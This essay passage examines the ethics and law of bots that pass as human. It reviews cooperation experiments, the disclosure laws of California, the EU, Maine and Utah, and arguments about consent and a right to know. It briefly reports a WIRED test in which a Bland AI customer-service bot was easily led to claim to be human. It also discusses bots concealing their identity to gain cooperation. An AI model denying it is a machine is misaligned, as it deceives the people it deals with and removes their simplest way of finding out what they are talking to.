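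Players have more reason to keep a promise when they expect to meet the same partner again. In the GPT-4 experiment, partners changed every round, so players could break promises without consequences, and many did. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the same partner usually returned for another round, so keeping a promise was also good strategy. The high cooperation rates in that experiment may owe as much to self-interest as to any goodwill towards the machine.

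Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty even when the machine earned money for a person, so a machine's having no use for money cannot fully explain why people cooperate less with it. They also let participants tailor ChatGPT's decisions by answering seven questions about their own personality, but this did not improve how others treated it. They did not test a machine whose earnings went to nobody, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have been larger in that case.

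In a group, the penalty may depend on how many of the others are machines. Makovi and colleagues told some groups that one or two of the other three players were machines, and these groups contributed as much as groups labelled entirely human. A single human beneficiary may be enough to make people generous, or people may find it harder to exploit machines when doing so would also hurt humans. The researchers included the mixed groups as an exploration, and tested them only under the basic rules.

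Nationality cannot explain the whole conflict, because the two British experiments had opposite results and the Chinese one produced both outcomes in one population. But it may affect how readily people exploit a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in the United States exploited cooperative artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally.

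## Disclosure laws and the ethics of machines that pass as human

### Four laws on disclosure

California's governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) on 28 September 2018, less than five months after Google demonstrated Duplex. The law targets bots that pose as people, but it does not require every bot to identify itself. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about whether the bot is human. The user must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote.

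People who use a bot are not liable under the law if they disclose that it is a bot, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. A company does not need this defense if its bot deceives nobody about a sale or a vote. Schwartz (2019), writing for lawyers, concluded that the law left public-service bots largely unaffected.

The definitions in California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* narrow the law further. A bot is an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. "Online" means on a public-facing website or app, so phone calls like Duplex's would probably fall outside the law.

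The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended disclosure to bots used for any purpose, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. The narrow wording was still in the state's code in May 2026. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. However, it excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

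The European Union's AI Act goes much further. Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not depend on a sale, a vote or any intent to deceive. It does not apply to certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, or where the fact is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

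Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July but deferred only certain obligations under the article, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published after the amendment was adopted, give the same starting date.

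These guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. They limit the "obvious" exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The exception does not apply merely because people know chatbots exist, a company calls its bot an "assistant", or a notice appears in the terms and conditions. An AI agent that makes bookings must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, as Duplex would have had to do.

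In 2025, the US states of Maine and Utah passed laws that require AI disclosure under different conditions. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) requires a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable consumer might take the bot for a human, whatever the company intended. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business must ordinarily disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction when the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. Licensed professionals must disclose at the start if they use generative AI for high-risk interactions such as personal medical or financial advice.

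### A help-desk bot that passes as human

Suppose a router company puts a bot on its support page. The bot runs on a large language model, has a human first name and a photograph, and never mentions it is a machine. It gives accurate help and sells nothing.

| Law | What triggers the duty or liability | Result for this bot |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Intent to deceive people in order to make a sale or sway a vote | Probably lawful without disclosure |
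| EU, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Must disclose by the first interaction |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer might think the bot is human | Must disclose, if customer support counts as trade |
| Utah | A clear question from the consumer | May stay silent until a customer asks |

If the bot started selling upgrades, whether it was lawful in California would depend on what it told customers. "I have this model at home" is a false statement that encourages a purchase. An accurate recommendation from a bot posing as the same employee might still be lawful, because the statute covers only bots that deceive people about the content of the message as well as about the bot's identity.

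In Utah, asking "Am I talking to a real person?" would trigger the duty to disclose, but saying "You reply very quickly" probably would not. A company can avoid having to judge such cases, and is protected from enforcement, if its bot identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Otherwise the company risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation.

In the EU, the company could not avoid disclosure by arguing that its bot is obviously a machine. The Commission gives help-desk chatbots as an example of systems that users must be told are AI, because users may think a person wrote the replies. The duty would not apply if employees properly reviewed the bot's drafts and sent them as their own, but having an employee who could step in is not enough.

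### What the experiment can tell a legislator

The 2019 experiment gives legislators reason to expect that disclosure may reduce cooperation, as it did by about ten percentage points in that game. The results cannot show whether disclosure is worth this loss, because that depends partly on how much people value knowing whether they are dealing with a machine, which the researchers did not measure.

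The experiment also does not compare disclosure with silence, a comparison that a legislator choosing between the European rule and Utah's needs. The closest evidence comes from Dvorak and colleagues, whose participants treated a partner who might have delegated to ChatGPT much as they treated a human.

Cooperation can fall even when a disclosure law is working as intended. According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) exists so that people can make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust accordingly. A law with these aims is supposed to change behaviour. Extra caution benefits customers if a help-desk bot gives worse advice than they assume, but is harmful if the bot deserves more trust than they give it.

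European researchers can still gather the missing evidence. The AI Act exempts systems put into service solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give as an example a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation.

### The argument for consent in advance

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues do not recommend letting bots pass as human, but they sketch how it might be justified. They hold that the people who would be deceived must make the choice themselves, because otherwise the deception would violate their autonomy and dignity. People might accept the deception if they knew that disclosure would make their dealings with machines worse, and if they cared enough about the difference.

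A bot cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human, because the request reveals that it is a bot. People would instead have to agree beforehand to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. The paper leaves open whether such a policy could be ethical or socially acceptable.

The 2019 paper offers major orchestras' blind auditions as a precedent. Musicians play out of the jury's sight, so the jury cannot tell who they are or, in particular, whether they are women. Citing a 2000 study by Goldin and Rouse, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the practice as a success in reducing discrimination. They add that blind hiring helps employers find better candidates whom prejudice might have excluded. If people accept being blind to the candidates they hire, they might also accept being blind to the machines they deal with.

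Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concede that concealing a bot's identity differs in an important way from blind hiring, which serves both fairness and efficiency. Nobody owes fairness to a bot, and concealing what it is may conflict with respect for the person it deals with.

Another weakness of the analogy is that an audition jury knows the screen hides who is playing, and nobody tells it anything false, such as that every candidate is a man. The 2019 experiment came closer to doing that, because it told people that a bot was human. Auditions are therefore a good precedent for agreeing not to know something, but a poor one for agreeing to believe something false, and screens may have helped women less than the 2000 study suggests.

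The hidden fact also matters more in a conversation than in a blind audition. A violinist's sex has no bearing on how well she plays, but a caller may reasonably want to know whether they are talking to someone who can bend a rule or take responsibility for a promise.

### The case for a right to know

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute who had no part in the experiment, told el-Showk that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, and at a minimum wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also pointed out that dealing with another person can have social and psychological benefits that are hard to quantify, and that developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook them. Measuring the cooperation rate would not show whether those benefits had been lost.

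Talal Rahwan told the same reporter that the team preferred not to take a position on policy, but that a blanket policy "may not always be optimal for all objectives". This differs less from Mittelstadt's default than it may seem to, since a default can have exceptions. But under that default, a company that wanted to conceal its bot would have to justify the exception, and the 2019 result alone would be a weak justification.

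The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a much broader case for disclosure in a 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He called machines that pass as people "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban their creation. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he feared that powerful companies and governments would use counterfeit people to capture attention and exploit people's fears until they accepted their own subjugation. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, quoted this part of the essay and called the proposal sensible, but the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay "alarmist".

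Dennett's political argument concerns the subjugation of voters, and it does not obviously justify banning a bot that repairs routers. His comparison with counterfeit money applies more widely. A shopkeeper who knowingly accepts a forged banknote has consented to it, but the forgery still harms everyone else who uses money, because it gives them reason to doubt genuine notes. If undisclosed bots make people doubt genuine humans in the same way, then the consent of the person deceived is not enough, because the bots also harm people who have not consented.

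Two of the 2019 authors, Bonnefon and Talal Rahwan, have since studied other ways to raise cooperation. In a 2025 paper with Makovi, they tested rewards and punishments. They acknowledge in the paper that letting machines pretend to be human can be very effective, but note that it breaches the transparency requirements in many emerging codes of AI ethics.

### Would a policy of permitted deception work?

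Consent to a general practice can sometimes excuse a particular deception. Poker players cannot complain about a bluff, because each of them chose to play a game that includes bluffing and can leave. But a policy adopted by a legislature or by majority vote would also bind people who opposed it. The policy might make the deception lawful, but those people would not have consented to it.

Individual consent may be more practical than the 2019 paper allows. A company could ask customers, when they open an account, whether they mind not being told if they are dealing with a person or a bot. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Asking in advance would not reveal whether any later conversation is with a bot, and the company could tell customers who object every time.

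Customers who remember agreeing to be deceived will know that any friendly employee might be a bot. They are uncertain but not deceived, so there is no deception for their consent to excuse. Customers who have forgotten can still be deceived, but it is harder to claim that they are taking part willingly.

It also matters who gains from the extra cooperation. Rovatsos asked whether AI systems should ever be allowed to lie to us "for our own benefit". A caller whose router works sooner benefits, but when a customer accepts a worse price because they feel awkward haggling with a supposed human, the company gains at their expense. A policy would have to distinguish between these cases, and the companies that know the most about them would also have the most reason to exaggerate the benefit to customers.

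Whether people would agree to let bots pass as human depends partly on why they defect against them. Someone who wrongly expects a bot to cheat may lose by defecting, and could sensibly accept concealment as protection against their own mistake. But if they defect because they feel free to exploit a machine, they are not making a mistake, and concealment takes away an advantage they would rather keep. They might still agree to it in exchange for their own bots being allowed to pass as human. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dvorak and colleagues used, however, this bargain would be worth little, because disclosure reduced the two sides' combined earnings by less than 1 per cent.

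A hypothetical example illustrates Dennett's worry about real humans. Suppose bots handle 400 of a company's 1,000 daily conversations, and customers cooperate ten points less with a partner they believe is a bot. If the bots disclose that they are bots, cooperation falls by ten points in those 400 conversations, an average of four points across all 1,000. If the bots instead pass as human, but customers know that 40 per cent of conversations involve one, their reluctance may spread to every conversation. If it is proportional to the chance of meeting a bot, cooperation falls by four points in each. The average loss is the same, but 60 per cent of it now falls on conversations with human employees.

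On these assumptions, a policy of concealment gains nothing if customers know about it. Such a policy helps only if customers underestimate the number of bots, or if suspecting that they are dealing with a bot affects them less than knowing it would. The 2019 experiment gives some reason for concern, because participants also cooperated less with humans whom the researchers had labelled as bots. Dvorak and colleagues' results are more reassuring, but they come from one-off decisions. Years of discovering that friendly employees were bots might make people more suspicious.

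### Silence and false claims

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues write of machines that "passively let people think" they are human, but their experiment used an outright false statement. A bot can pass as human in ways ranging from passive to active. It can say nothing about what it is, it can have a human name, a photograph or Duplex's "ums" and "ahs", or it can answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is a person.

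California's failed bill treated these forms of concealment separately. It would have required a bot to disclose what it was before any interaction, to answer truthfully when asked, and not to try to mislead people about its identity (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). The committee's analysis cites a 2024 test by WIRED magazine of a customer-service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the testers easily got the bot to claim to be human.

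A false answer is harder to justify than silence. Silence may leave a caller with a belief they never thought about and do not much care about, but a caller who asks has shown that the answer matters to them, and a lie takes away their simplest way of finding out. A sincere question about whether they are talking to a machine also undermines the argument from advance consent, because it shows that the caller is no longer content not to know. A policy could permit silence but forbid denial, much as Utah's law does for ordinary consumer transactions.

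A rule that requires a bot to identify itself only when asked protects only people who think to ask, and a convincing bot gives them little reason to. The European Commission therefore expects a bot to identify itself again when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about what they are talking to.
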